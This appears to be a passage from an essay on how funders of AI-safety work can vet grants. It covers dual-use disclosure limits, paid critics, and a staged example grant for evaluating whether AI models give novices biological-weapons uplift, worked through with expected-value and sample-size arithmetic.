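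Some findings help both safety researchers and people who want to build more dangerous systems. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders consider sharing these only with people who work on safeguards, perhaps through a government institute. They add that this is often the wrong choice, because secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes and build on the work. Restricting access is easier to justify for a list of steps that help someone make a weapon than for a training method that rivals will probably discover anyway.

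### Paying people to argue against a grant

People who have spent weeks on a proposal may stop looking for ways it could do harm. Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk, and that outside experts then look for faults in the explanation. They suggest asking how much the project would reduce risk, how it might increase risk, and whether changes could prevent the harm.

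The value of such a review depends on how often critics block good projects. Suppose nine proposals in ten would each do 2 units of good and the tenth would do 8 units of harm. Funding all of them does an average of 1 unit of good per proposal. If critics stop half the harmful projects and a tenth of the good ones, the average rises to 1.22. If they stop half the harmful projects but more than about 22% of the good ones, the funder would do better without them.

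Nobody has published evidence on whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's new outside panel improves its grants. The fund could learn something by recording each panel member's objections and checking later which ones proved correct. It would learn more if it funded some disputed projects and refused others that looked equally promising.

### One grant from proposal to stopping rule

Suppose a laboratory asks for $3 million over two years to test whether AI models can help beginners make biological weapons. The laboratory predicts that models will be able to do this in about a year. The funder can't be sure of that, so it divides the grant into stages based on the kinds of test Karnofsky describes.

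| Stage | Cost and length | What the laboratory does | When the funder stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study with human experts | $400,000, 4 months | Beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with an expert to advise them | Expert advice makes little difference |
| Quick tests | $1.1 million, 8 months | Turns the experts' conversations into questions for AI models | No developer agrees to run the tests and state what it will do about a bad result |
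| Larger trial | $1.5 million, 12 months | Repeats the first study with an AI model as the adviser | Models remain far below the experts on the quick tests |

The first stage can show that the whole idea is wrong. If a patient human expert can't help beginners much, an AI with the same knowledge probably can't either, and the funder has saved $2.6 million.

The funder has made an if-then commitment to release the money for the trial as soon as a model answers half the questions as well as the experts did. The trial will start early if models improve faster than the laboratory predicted, and the funder will hold the money for longer if they improve more slowly.

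The funder also has to decide in advance what an unclear result would mean. Suppose 4 of 40 beginners succeed without AI and 10 of another 40 succeed with it. The rise is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31, so the result is consistent with AI making no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 23, but the budget may not cover four times as many people. The agreement with the developer could therefore require it to keep its strongest safeguards unless the trial rules out a large effect.

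A year is also a long time for a trial. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold before the trial ends. The laboratory could run the trial in shorter rounds and use the newest available model in each.

The project has little commercial value, so it easily passes the test of usefulness. Circulating the material is a bigger problem, because the experts' conversations reveal which steps beginners find hardest. The laboratory should share these conversations only with the AI Security Institute and the safety teams that need them. Keeping the test questions private also makes models less likely to memorise the answers during training. Two independent scientists could inspect everything and publish their opinion of the methods.

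The funder then pays two people to argue against the grant. A biologist might object that success on harmless tasks is weak evidence of the ability to make a real weapon. A policy specialist might predict that a developer will treat a good result as permission to release a model sooner. In response, the funder could require the laboratory to state in every report which dangers it did not test.

Finally, the funder writes down signs of harm that would end the grant. These could include a developer training its model on the test questions, or repeatedly advertising a pass as proof of safety after the laboratory has objected. Ending the grant wouldn't undo a leak of the experts' conversations, so the laboratory has to show that it can store them securely before it receives the first payment.

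### When caution does harm

If these checks delay the grant by three months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 before work begins, and the first tests may be out of date sooner. A similar delay hardly matters for a doctoral scholarship.

Waiting can also remove options, because other people may go ahead with what the funder postponed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He still argues for slowing down, so the objection doesn't rule out every delay.

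Some grants create options that other people will control. Suppose a system for tracking advanced chips would do 10 units of good if a government used it to enforce a treaty, and 12 units of harm if a government used it to dominate its rivals. If the chance of good use is 60% and the chance of harmful use is 40%, a funder who could withhold the system from a government that would misuse it would expect 6 units of good. If any future government can use it, the expected value is only 1.2 units. A funder who treats the system as a harmless way to keep options open would therefore value it at five times what it is worth.

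A funder can save time by checking grants most carefully when mistakes would be hardest to undo. A $50,000 course for new researchers may need only one outside opinion, because the funder can decline to pay for it again. A decision to help start another AI developer deserves months of debate, because the company may keep building more powerful systems long after the funder has changed its mind.
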